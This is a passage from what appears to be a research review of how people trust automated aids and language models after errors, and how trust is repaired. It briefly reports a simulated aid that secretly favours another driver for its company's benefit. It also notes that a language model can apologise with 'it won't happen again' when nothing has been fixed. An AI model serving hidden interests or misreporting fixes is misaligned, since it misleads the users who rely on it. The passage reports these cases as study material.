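In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) confirmed the benefit for diagnoses with 88 students and a newer version of the same simulation. Half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. For all students, the aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end of the session. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the early error accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant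 difference.

Checking more information does not prevent every error. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information that contradicted it. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned them afterwards, four appeared to have looked at the figures out of habit, without properly taking them in or comparing them with the diagnosis. Training people to open the right displays may therefore address only part of the problem.

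Failures during training can also give people the wrong idea of how often a machine fails. The aid in the 2008 study missed 20% of faults during training. If trainees expected the same from a machine that misses 2%, they would check too much or reject good advice. Trainers can use frequent failures to teach what each kind of failure looks like, but they also need to tell trainees how rare they are in practice.

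### Teaching people where language models fail

Developers can also tell users directly which kinds of cases a system handles badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposed this approach, with developers finding these groups of cases through testing. It can help with a language model only if the model's errors fall into groups that people can recognise and that are few enough to remember.

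In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people the failure patterns of two systems. The lessons made people more accurate when they classified images with the help of an image-recognition model, but not when they answered exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the disappointing GPT-3.5 result in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

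Stringham and colleagues used two measures to decide whether a group of cases was worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. A group such as "hard problems" may have high coverage but a low error ratio, because the model gets many hard problems right. People who ignored the model on every hard problem would lose those correct answers.

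They applied these measures to 4,900 school maths problems, grouped by the skill each required, and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong at least one time in three. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user of GPT-4o would have much less to learn, but could learn it perfectly and still encounter almost nine-tenths of the model's errors. Other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns, and both models are now old. But if better models tend to have more scattered errors, teaching people a few rules will prevent a smaller share of those models' errors.

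Stringham and colleagues also found that automated methods of discovering the patterns gave mixed results, so the 2023 lessons may have taught people inaccurate patterns. In their own user study, lessons based on known patterns helped people predict when the model would fail but did not make the team more accurate. One possible reason is that people can know when to reject an answer without knowing the right one. Someone who rightly distrusts a language model's solution to a maths problem may be unable to solve it themselves, whereas Marvin's "compute" button always supplied the correct answer.

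Explaining how a system works is a poor substitute for showing where it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people read a description of either what a writing assistant did or how it worked, then used it to write a cover letter. The assistant occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read how it worked understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that people who won more often in a game with an AI partner estimated its abilities more accurately. It concludes that users need to study the system's behaviour as well as the technology. However, skilled players may simply have been better at both winning and judging their partner.

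Researchers mean different things by "mental model", which makes such results hard to compare. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to elicit people's understanding of AI and found that their definitions and methods varied. A user who can explain how a language model generates text may score well in a study that asks for that explanation and badly in one that asks them to predict the model's errors.

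### When a machine fails on easy tasks

Language models can fail at simple tasks, such as counting the letters in a word, after succeeding at difficult ones. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities the "jagged frontier". It contradicts the common assumption that the same tasks are hard for machines and people.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how an AI tool's errors affect people's reliance on it. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written request. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. Each success earned 50 cents, so participants had reason to bid more if they thought the tool was more likely to succeed.

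Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents), although Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more.

Participants noticed the number of errors but adjusted their bids too little. If the tool's success rate stayed the same, a bidder who cared only about average winnings would offer 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants' bids dropped by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own requests for the new diagrams, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstrations, which would lower their bids at every error rate. But this expectation would explain the small drop only if it lowered bids much more for the better tool.

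The average bids do not show whether participants learned the error boundary. Participants who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, while participants who saw it fail on complex diagrams should do the opposite. Both groups could have the same average bid, whether they learned the boundary very well or very poorly.

Anthis and colleagues suggest distinguishing how well a machine's abilities match the user's expectations from how clearly the user can see those abilities. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, since it excels at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people rely on it readily because they know what it can do. In the experiment, both error patterns varied with the complexity of the diagrams and should have been about equally easy to see. An uneven pattern that is also hard to see might reduce reliance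 more.

### When an update moves the boundary

Users' knowledge of a machine may become outdated when its developer updates it. In another related paper from 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that updating to a more accurate system can make a team perform worse. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right. An update with low compatibility introduces errors in cases where users have learned to trust the machine.

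The assembly-line payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose that out of every 100 objects, the old Marvin is wrong about the 20 small circles, and a worker has learned to override it on exactly those. The developer then releases one of two updates, each of which halves the number of errors:

| Version of Marvin | Accuracy | Compatibility | Score if the worker keeps the old rule | Score once the worker learns the new boundary |
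|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: wrong about 20 small circles | 80% | – | $3.20 | – |
| Update A: wrong about 10 small red circles | 90% | 100% | $3.20 | $3.60 |
| Update B: wrong about 10 large red squares | 90% | 87.5% | $1.20 | $3.60 |

*An invented example with the payoffs from Bansal and colleagues. Scores are per 100 objects.*

With update A, the worker loses nothing by continuing as before. With update B, the worker still overrides Marvin on 20 small circles that it now gets right, and accepts its answers on 10 squares that it now gets wrong. This outdated knowledge lowers the worker's score to $1.20, while a newcomer who knew nothing about Marvin's errors and accepted every answer would earn $2.00.

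Learning the new boundary eventually makes up for the loss, but slowly. The worker earns $2.00 less than with the old version for every 100 objects judged by the old rule, and 40 cents more for every 100 judged after learning the new boundary. Recovering from each 100 objects judged by the old rule takes another 500. If developers release more updates like B before the worker has recovered, the worker could end up worse off than with the first version, even though accuracy has risen with every update.

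This matters for language models, which developers replace every few months. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that rapid changes to the models keep moving the limits of what they can do. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o differ on school maths, so a user who had learned the older model's five weak skills would have needed to learn a different set for the newer one.

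When a new model is much better, the main harm from outdated knowledge may be undertrust. If a third update were wrong about only one large square in every 100 objects, a worker who still overrode it on small circles would earn $3.00, while one who accepted everything would earn $3.80. Users who learned a model's weaknesses a year ago may now be doing work by hand that its successor does well.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers penalise new errors during training, so that an update still gets right most of what the previous version got right. Users of a commercial model cannot do this, but they can keep a set of past tasks with known answers and run it again after each update. That would reveal some new failures before they occur at work, as well as some old weaknesses that users no longer need to work around.

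### What the machine learns about its partner

To divide tasks by ability, a team also needs to know where the person is likely to fail. In *Building Shared Mental Models between Humans and AI for Effective Collaboration*, Kaur, Williams and Lasecki (2019) proposed a way for the machine to learn this in a task like Marvin's. The machine would predict the person's answer on each object, and the person would confirm or correct it. They suggested comparing the team's results before and after this learning, but did not carry out the experiment.

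When a team includes more than one machine, the machines' models of each other also matter. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, studied a person making decisions with two AI agents. When the agents' models were incompatible with each other, the whole team worked together less well. A person who understands each agent separately may therefore still struggle to predict what the two will do together.

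In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how well a language model keeps track of the common ground it has established with its partner, meaning the knowledge that both share and know they share. Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and then four others with GPT-4.1 through text chat. In each puzzle, a "helper" could see the target pattern and had to guide a "worker" in choosing four of 24 similar-looking pieces and putting them in place. The model was the helper for half the participants and the worker for the rest. In half the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

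The same pieces appeared in all four puzzles, so pairs could have agreed on short names for them and made fewer mistakes each time, as pairs of people did in earlier studies. Pairs with GPT-4.1 did not solve more puzzles as they went on. They solved significantly more when the helper could see the worker's progress, because the helper could then spot a misplaced piece without relying on the conversation.

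The chat logs show some of what went wrong. One participant told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction when the same piece came up in the next puzzle. Another asked whether a piece was right, and the model replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next instruction. When helpers could not see the board, pairs asked for and gave fewer clarifications, whereas human pairs in earlier research talked more to make up for the missing view.

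Participants adapted more than the model did. The model labelled the pieces with identification numbers, and some participants began to use these numbers instead of describing the patterns. The model kept using long descriptions, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", where a person would soon have said "the checkerboard". Participants partly learned how to make themselves understood, but the model did not reliably apply their corrections later.

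The experiment had only ten people in each combination of role and view, so it could have missed a modest improvement over the four puzzles. It also had no human pairs of its own for comparison. Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, which was no longer current when they published. They used the newer GPT-5.2 to classify the chat messages, but not to solve the puzzles.

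## Experiments on how one failure changes trust

People can learn about a machine's error boundary from each failure they notice. A failure may also lower their trust in the whole machine, including on cases it handles well. To find out how far trust falls and whether it recovers, researchers ask participants to rate their trust many times during a task. A single rating at the end could be the same whether trust fell and recovered or never changed.

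### A pasteurisation plant with a faulty pump

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, controlling its two pumps and heater by hand or leaving any of them to an automatic controller. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle's *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked, but fell sharply when a pump failed on trial 26 and again when one failed on trial 40.

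Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) add in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* that one fault lasted a single trial and the other lasted all of a day's trials. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation based on experiments with a plant of this kind, Lee (1992) found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

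Lee and Moray described this with an equation in which trust on each trial depends on trust on the previous trial, on how well the plant is performing, and on any fault in the current or previous trial. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each trial with a fault lowers trust by 2 points, and 60% of any loss carries over to the next trial. If the fault lasts one trial, trust is 2 points below normal on that trial, then 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 points below on the next three. If the fault continues, the loss grows from 2 points to 3.2 and then 3.9, and levels off at 5. In this model, trust recovers within a few trials of the fault ending, however long the operator has used the machine.

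Participants' ratings may have followed the plant's performance partly because of the instructions. Dekarske and colleagues point out that the instructions asked them to assess "the plant's performance" by its predictability and dependability, among other things. An operator who thought about the pump in some other way had little opportunity to say so.

### Two feedback loops

Reichenbach and colleagues proposed that trust depends on two feedback loops. In the first, each time a machine gives good advice, people trust it a little more and check it a little less. If the machine is reliable, this rarely causes trouble, so the habit strengthens. A failure starts the opposite loop, in which trust falls and people go back to checking.

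They looked for both loops in their experiment with the spacecraft life-support aid, using the two groups of students who received 20 correct diagnoses over two hours. In the group that saw no early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks. One wrong diagnosis at the end then lowered it to slightly below where it had started.

The other group saw a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. Their trust fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the first group's level. When the aid failed again at the end, their trust fell by less than it had the first time.

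The early failure also had a lasting effect on behaviour. Students who had seen it opened 97.4% of the information they needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. They also accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end less often, so their lower trust helped them. If people trust an aid too much to begin with, a lasting fall in trust is not harmful.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) drew the same conclusion about the two loops. Their participants also experienced 20 successes and one or two failures in a version of the same simulation, so the two publications may not be independent evidence.

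### Gains and losses over forty trials

How much a typical failure lowers trust is hard to estimate from only one or two failures per person. Yang and colleagues exposed 75 people to up to 12 failures each. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, they then saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and gave a final answer. After learning whether that answer was right, they rated their trust in the aid on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

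| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

*Results from Yang and colleagues. They left out two other combinations because these almost never occurred.*

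Wrong advice lowered trust more than right advice raised it. When participants' own answers were right both times, the loss was 3.1 times the gain (3.7 against 1.2). When their own answers were wrong both times, the loss was 2.6 times the gain (4.2 against 1.6).

The final outcome also affected trust. Participants who had the right answer and kept it despite wrong advice lost 3.7 points of trust, while those who gave it up to follow the advice lost 5.0. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the advice was equally bad in both cases. But participants chose whether to follow the aid, and they probably followed it more readily when they trusted it more, so those who followed it may have had more trust to lose. To rule this out, researchers would need to vary the outcome independently of the participant's choice.

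Participants gained more trust when the aid was right about a picture they had got wrong (1.9 points) than when it was right about one they had also got right (1.2). Yang and colleagues treat this as another bias, a contrast between the aid's performance and one's own. It could also be sensible, because an aid that succeeds where its user fails is more useful than one that only succeeds on cases the user could have handled alone. Participants also lost more trust when the aid failed on a picture they had first got right (5.0 points against 4.2), but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

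### Trust as a running count

A model by Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, can be used to check whether people overreact to failure, as they may seem to from these losses. The model represents trust as the mean of a Beta distribution, a probability curve over values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, determine the curve's shape, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The starting values reflect the trust a person has before seeing the machine work.

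Suppose a user starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, and each success adds 1. After 20 successes, *a* is 22 and *b* is still 2, so trust is 22/24, or 0.917. Then the machine fails:

| | Failure adds 3 to *b* | Failure adds 1 to *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the failure | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Trust after the failure | 0.815 | 0.880 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.917 | 33 | 11 |

The user in the left-hand column gives a failure three times the weight of a success, which looks like an overreaction. The user in the right-hand column weights them equally, yet that user's trust still falls by 0.037 after one failure. A success instead would have raised it by only 0.003, so the failure moves trust 11 times as far. This is because someone who already trusts a machine highly expects it to succeed and learns little when it does.

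With equal weights, the loss from a failure is always *a*/*b* times the gain from a success. A large drop therefore suggests bias only if it is larger than this ratio predicts.

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, trust ended at 57, 74 and 82 out of 100 in the groups with 70, 80 and 90% reliability. If we treat these ratings as proportions, people who gave equal weight to success and failure would lose 1.3, 2.8 and 4.4 times as much trust after a failure as they gained after a success, or 2.9 times on average. The measured ratios were 2.6 and 3.1. The comparison is rough because trust varied during the task, but it gives no sign that people weighted one outcome much more than the other.

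The same holds for a construction robot in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025). Average trust was 65.3 before participants worked with the robot, 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully, and 57.0 after it failed. The loss (19.5 points) was larger than the gain (11.2 points). But a model that weights success and failure equally, with starting values that reproduce the first two ratings, predicts 57.8 after the failure, so a drop of this size is possible without any extra weight on failure. Three averages cannot confirm the model, however, and the robot showed a happy face after its success, which may have increased the gain.

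Guo and Yang tested more directly whether failures carry extra weight by fitting the model to individuals. They used data from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of searching for threats in images from four simulated drones. For most participants, the best-fitting weight was larger for a failure than for a success. The model's predictions of trust were typically off by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation.

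Giving failures extra weight affects trust most in the long run. If a machine succeeds with probability *r*, and a failure counts *k* times as much as a success, trust eventually settles at *r*/(*r* + *k*(1 − *r*)). With equal weights, trust settles at *r*, the machine's reliability. If failures count three times as much, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75. Trust never recovers fully because new failures occur before the effect of the old ones has gone.

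The model also predicts that trust will recover more slowly than it first grew, because each new success counts for less once a person has seen many cases. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports that people who rated an automated system at a series of road intersections regained trust after a period when the system was unreliable, but more slowly than they had first gained it.

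Some people don't follow such a pattern. Four of Guo and Yang's 39 participants reported almost no trust throughout, and some others' trust swung widely from trial to trial. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability is constant and that the user learns at once whether it succeeded. Both assumptions are often false for a coding assistant, because an update may change its ability and its errors may go unnoticed for months.

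### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

In the early 2000s, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people might give machine failures extra weight because they expect automation to be nearly perfect. Errors then stand out and are easy to remember. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. In a 2007 review, Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann compared trust in automation with trust in human advisers, whom people expect to make mistakes. The schema implies that trust in a machine will start higher than trust in a person and fall further after the same error.

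High expectations alone would not have this effect in the Beta model. If two users have the same amount of experience, the drop after a failure is proportional to their trust beforehand, so a user at 0.95 loses only about a quarter more than a user at 0.76. More experience makes expectations firmer and the drop smaller. For one error to destroy trust, people would have to think of machines as either working or broken. That can be reasonable for a pocket calculator, where one wrong sum suggests that others will be wrong too, but it is much less reasonable for image-recognition software, which is expected to make occasional errors.

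The best-known evidence that people judge machines more harshly comes from experiments on "algorithm aversion", a term Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced in 2015. Participants chose whether a statistical model or a person would make forecasts, such as how well business students would perform, and earned money for accuracy. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. This is stronger evidence of bias than a drop in ratings, because participants gave up money by choosing the worse forecaster. However, they had seen a series of imperfect forecasts, so the result does not show how a single failure affects trust.

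Later studies have not always found that people are harder on machines, as Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*. Guo's *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found the opposite. Forty participants built figures out of blocks by following a teammate's spoken instructions. Half had a human teammate who was working with the researcher, and half had a robot with a human-like face. In the second of three rounds, the teammate gave instructions designed to produce the wrong figure.

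| Average rating | Human: before mistake | Human: after mistake | Robot: before mistake | Robot: after mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 6.32 | 4.31 | 6.19 | 4.39 |
| Benevolence | 5.39 | 5.22 | 3.36 | 4.54 |
| Willingness to rely | 6.10 | 4.35 | 4.71 | 4.34 |
| Overall trust | 5.94 | 4.63 | 4.75 | 4.42 |

*Ratings from the Delft experiment.*

Overall trust fell by 1.3 points after the person's mistake and by 0.3 after the robot's. But ratings of competence, the measure closest to cognitive trust, fell by about the same amount for both (2.0 and 1.8). These ratings had also started at about the same level, so participants did not expect the robot to be more capable than a person.

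The difference in overall trust came from the other two measures. Participants rated the robot's benevolence 1.2 points higher after its mistake than before. They had known it for longer by then, and it had admitted the error in a scripted line, which may have made it seem considerate. Willingness to rely on the robot had started low, so it had less room to fall. With 20 people in each group, these averages are imprecise, but they don't support the idea that one mistake damages a robot's reputation for competence more than a person's.

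### Early, late and severe errors

In the Beta model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust. One failure followed by 13 successes gives the same *a* and *b* as 13 successes followed by one failure. The model also gives all failures the same weight, whether they are trivial or life-threatening.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested how the severity and timing of a mistake affect trust in a study of 364 people. Participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. They then saw how a simulated AI classifier labelled 14 images. For most participants, the classifier made one mistake, which came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no mistakes. Every mistake was a false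 alarm, and a separate group of 117 people had rated how serious each possible mistake would be.

Trust at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. The severity of a late mistake made a larger difference. Trust averaged 2.72 when the mistake on the last image was severe and 3.35 when it was mild. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

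Giving more weight to a severe error is reasonable, since it does more harm to the user's goals. The effect of timing is harder to justify, because one late error is little evidence that the machine has begun to deteriorate. People may be giving recent events too much weight.

The statistical support is modest. When Freel and colleagues left out the participants who had seen no mistake, severity (p = 0.043) and timing (p = 0.047) still had significant effects, but the evidence that they reinforced each other weakened (p = 0.08). Freel and colleagues also conclude that late, severe errors harm trust in the military setting but not on social media. Compared with no error, such an error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 points on social media, though the social media difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each of the 16 groups had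 only about 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

Participants rated their trust only once, so those who saw the error first then saw 13 correct classifications before giving their rating, which gave their trust time to recover. In 2024 Patricia Kahr and colleagues measured trust repeatedly while people judged legal cases with the help of AI advice. Reported trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered, but reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors. The two studies are compatible if a single error lowers trust at any point but later successes usually repair it.

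Earlier experiments with robots gave conflicting results on when a failure damages trust most. According to Freel and colleagues, one found that a failure at the end of a task did the most damage, while another found that severe errors did more harm at the beginning. People may remember the end of a short task best but rely on first impressions when deciding whether to use a machine. An experiment that measures only final trust would miss any effect of first impressions on that decision.

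None of these experiments followed people using a current language model for their own work. The closest recent evidence is the 2026 experiment by Anthis and colleagues, in which people lowered their bids for an AI drawing tool by less than its errors justified, which suggests that they didn't expect it to be perfect.

### Following a robot that has failed

Trust can also fall without any change in what people do. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an exit that participants had not used, rather than the door they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including those it had guided badly.

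This shows that one failure can have little effect on reliance, but it is weaker evidence about trust. Participants had seconds to decide, and some may have thought that a robot in a fire would know something they did not. They may also have inferred from its apparent purpose that it was better at handling emergencies than at finding meeting rooms. That inference would be a dangerous example of functional specificity, because they had no evidence that the robot could do either.

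The Delft participants had time to reflect and were in no danger, yet their willingness to rely on the robot also changed little after its mistake. In both cases, the person depended on the robot for guidance. Users with an easy alternative, such as the human forecaster in Dietvorst's experiments, can switch to it as soon as they lose trust in the machine.

### When the damage lasts

In most of these experiments, trust began to recover once the machine worked again, though not always fully. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust in a robot that gave no explanation for its behaviour had only partly returned by the end of the session. But the sessions were short, and a person who needs 33 successes to regain full trust will not do so in ten trials.

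In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, a 2024 study by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, participants judged 300 times which of two colours was dominant in an image, with advice from an automated aid. In one group, trust fell even though the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In another, trust increased as reliability rose from 70% to 100%.

An aid that is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than a coin flip, so low trust was justified at the start, but it should not have lasted. In two later versions of the experiment, reliability rose by 10 points after each block of 50 trials, which raised the aid's cumulative success rate from 50% after the first block to 75% after the last. Even if a user gave failures three times the weight of successes, their trust would rise from 0.25 to 0.50, ignoring starting values. Overreaction to errors therefore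 cannot explain a continuing fall in trust.

The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, which ran the study, suggests that participants learned early that the aid was useless and stopped paying attention to its advice. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they had no other way to discover that the aid had improved.

Two later experiments, each with 80 participants in the analysis, did not find the same fall in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. Trust stayed flat as reliability rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, but reliance changed. Participants switched to the aid's answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. These two trends differed significantly from each other,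 but neither was significant on its own. Participants therefore responded to something about the aid's performance that their trust ratings did not record.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told participants the right answer after every trial. Trust still didn't change, so a lack of feedback cannot fully explain this. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after it became no better than chance. This difference is less certain than it looks, because the reported statistics suggest the analysis treated repeated ratings from the same person as coming from different people.

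In all three experiments, trust in an aid that began at 50% reliability did not rise as its reliability improved. The experiments tested a long run of early failures rather than a single one, but they suggest what would make the effect of one failure last. Trust can recover only if people keep seeing the machine succeed. Lee found that operators of the simulated plant monitored automatic controllers more often when they distrusted them. Those operators would soon notice that a repaired pump was working. Someone who can ignore a machine or switch to another tool may never learn that it has improved.

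In the Beta model, the user who needs 33 successes to recover from one failure will recover after 33 successful tasks if they keep giving the machine every task and can see the results. If they instead give it only one task in ten and never see how it would have done on the rest, recovery takes about 330 tasks, even if the machine makes no more mistakes. If they give it no tasks, their trust does not recover.

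An error is likely to do the most lasting damage to trust when it is serious enough to make people stop using the machine, when they have seen little good work from it before, and when they have an alternative.

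## Experiments on repairing and calibrating trust

Someone who gives up on a machine after a serious error may never find out that it usually works well. Designers can try to prevent this through trust repair, which covers apologies, denials of blame, explanations and renewed good performance. Researchers usually count a repair as successful if trust goes up. Calibration instead aims for accurate trust, which may be higher or lower than people's current trust.

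Suppose two image classifiers each make a mistake. One is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, but users estimate that both are right 75% of the time. Both programs then display the same apology, which raises the estimate to 85%. The apology reduces the error in users' estimate for the better classifier from 20 percentage points to 10, but it increases their overtrust in the worse one from 15 points to 25.

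As with the effects of warmth, researchers can distinguish repairing trust from calibrating it only by measuring separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. A convincing apology may raise both rates, and an alarming warning may lower both. People have become more discerning only if the gap between the rates widens.

### Apologies and denials

Many ideas about repair come from research on trust between people. In a 2004 experiment by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, participants watched videos of job candidates accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored trust better than a denial when the accusation suggested incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation suggested dishonesty.

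Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, looked for the same pattern with a machine. Students played taxi drivers in a computer simulation and chose customers using an automated aid called TED, which worked 80% of the time. TED's failures were of competence in one block of 200 trials, such as miscalculating a route, and of integrity in the other, such as giving the fare to a better-rated driver to help the company's reputation. After every failure, TED apologised to some students and denied fault to the others.

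| TED's response | Trust after competence failures | Trust after integrity failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Denial | 66.8 | 71.2 |

*Average trust among 65 students in Quinn's experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100.*

Students trusted the aid that apologised significantly less after integrity failures than after competence failures. With denials, the type of failure made no significant difference. Quinn argues that an apology for a miscalculation suggests the aid will try not to repeat it, while an apology for favouring the company admits that the aid did so on purpose. If so, the lower trust was reasonable, because the aid had admitted to serving somebody else's goals.

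It is less clear whether the apologies repaired trust, because every student received either apologies or denials, so there is no comparison with an aid that failed and gave no message. Only the first 20 students rated TED's integrity, and their ratings were almost the same in the two blocks (4.28 and 4.33 out of 7), so they may not have seen the integrity failures as failures of integrity. The messages changed ratings of trust, but Quinn found no significant differences in how much students said they relied on the aid or how quickly they made decisions. Quinn measured trust with a single question, which cannot separate cognitive from emotional trust.

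Quinn describes a 2015 experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which apologies and promises from a simulated robot guide did affect whether people relied on it, but only if the messages came immediately before people next decided whether to follow it. Perhaps the messages prompted people at the moment of choice and did little to restore trust in general.

Ewart de Visser and colleagues varied whether the adviser appeared as a plain machine, an avatar or a human. In their 2012 study, also reviewed by Quinn, people's trust followed the agent's actual performance more closely when the agent was more human-like. In their 2016 study, failures lowered trust ratings less when the agent was more human-like, and people complied with it more. Apologies raised trust whatever the agent looked like.

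The results of the two studies are compatible if people overreact to a plain machine's errors. Trust that falls less after failures would then follow performance more closely. But if the machine's errors justified the full fall, a smaller one would leave people trusting it too much. It is also unclear whether the effect is emotional. People may feel warmer towards an agent with a face, or they may expect it to make mistakes, which is a belief about its competence.

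Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had participants work with a robot that made several mistakes and followed them with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of the four fully restored ratings of the robot's ability or integrity, and denials worked worst. These ratings are closer to cognitive than to emotional trust. Incomplete repair is also the right outcome for a robot that keeps making mistakes.

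### Will it happen again?

Whether trust should recover depends largely on whether the failure is likely to recur. In *Alexa, how can I trust you again?*, Harris (2023) studied how people judge this when an AI teammate caused the failure. In an online experiment, just over 100 people read about a student project that received a B because a teammate called Vero had submitted its own version instead of the one the group had agreed on. In some versions of the story, Vero lacked the programming knowledge to carry out the plan, and in others it departed from the plan on purpose. Vero then either apologised or denied responsibility.

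Participants who thought the cause of the failure was stable expected less improvement from Vero (a strong correlation of −0.69). The effect of the apology is less clear. Harris concludes that a denial made the cause seem more stable than an apology did, but the reported average on the stability scale was lower after a denial (3.69) than after an apology (4.02).

Harris then had eight teams, with 21 people in all, rank items for survival tasks together with Vero, played by a hidden researcher. Neither the type of failure nor Vero's response significantly affected how people explained the failure, but with so few teams this is weak evidence that they have no effect. A stable cause was again linked to low expectations (−0.46). Both experiments mainly tested explanations of the failure, so they cannot show whether an apology restored either kind of trust or changed reliance.

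The link suggests that an honest repair message should include whether the fault has been fixed. "I'm sorry, it won't happen again" is useful if a developer has fixed it. But a language model can produce the same sentence when nothing in the model has changed, and it may repeat the error in the next conversation. The user would learn more from running the failed task again than from the apology.

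### Warnings given in advance

Designers can also warn people about possible failures in advance. In a driving-simulator experiment published in 2019, 47 people rode in a highly automated car and repeatedly rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale. Some learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and that the car would then stop safely at the roadside. They also experienced such a stop during practice. The others were told only that the car had a safe mode.

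The car malfunctioned during the main drive for about half of each group. Among the 11 of these people who had not received the detailed warning, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then returned to 5.55 at the next measurement. Among the 12 who had received it, average trust barely changed (5.75, 5.67 and 5.83). The fall was significant only in the group without the warning, but the analysis tested each group separately, which is weaker evidence of a difference than comparing them directly. The practice stop may have helped more than the information did.

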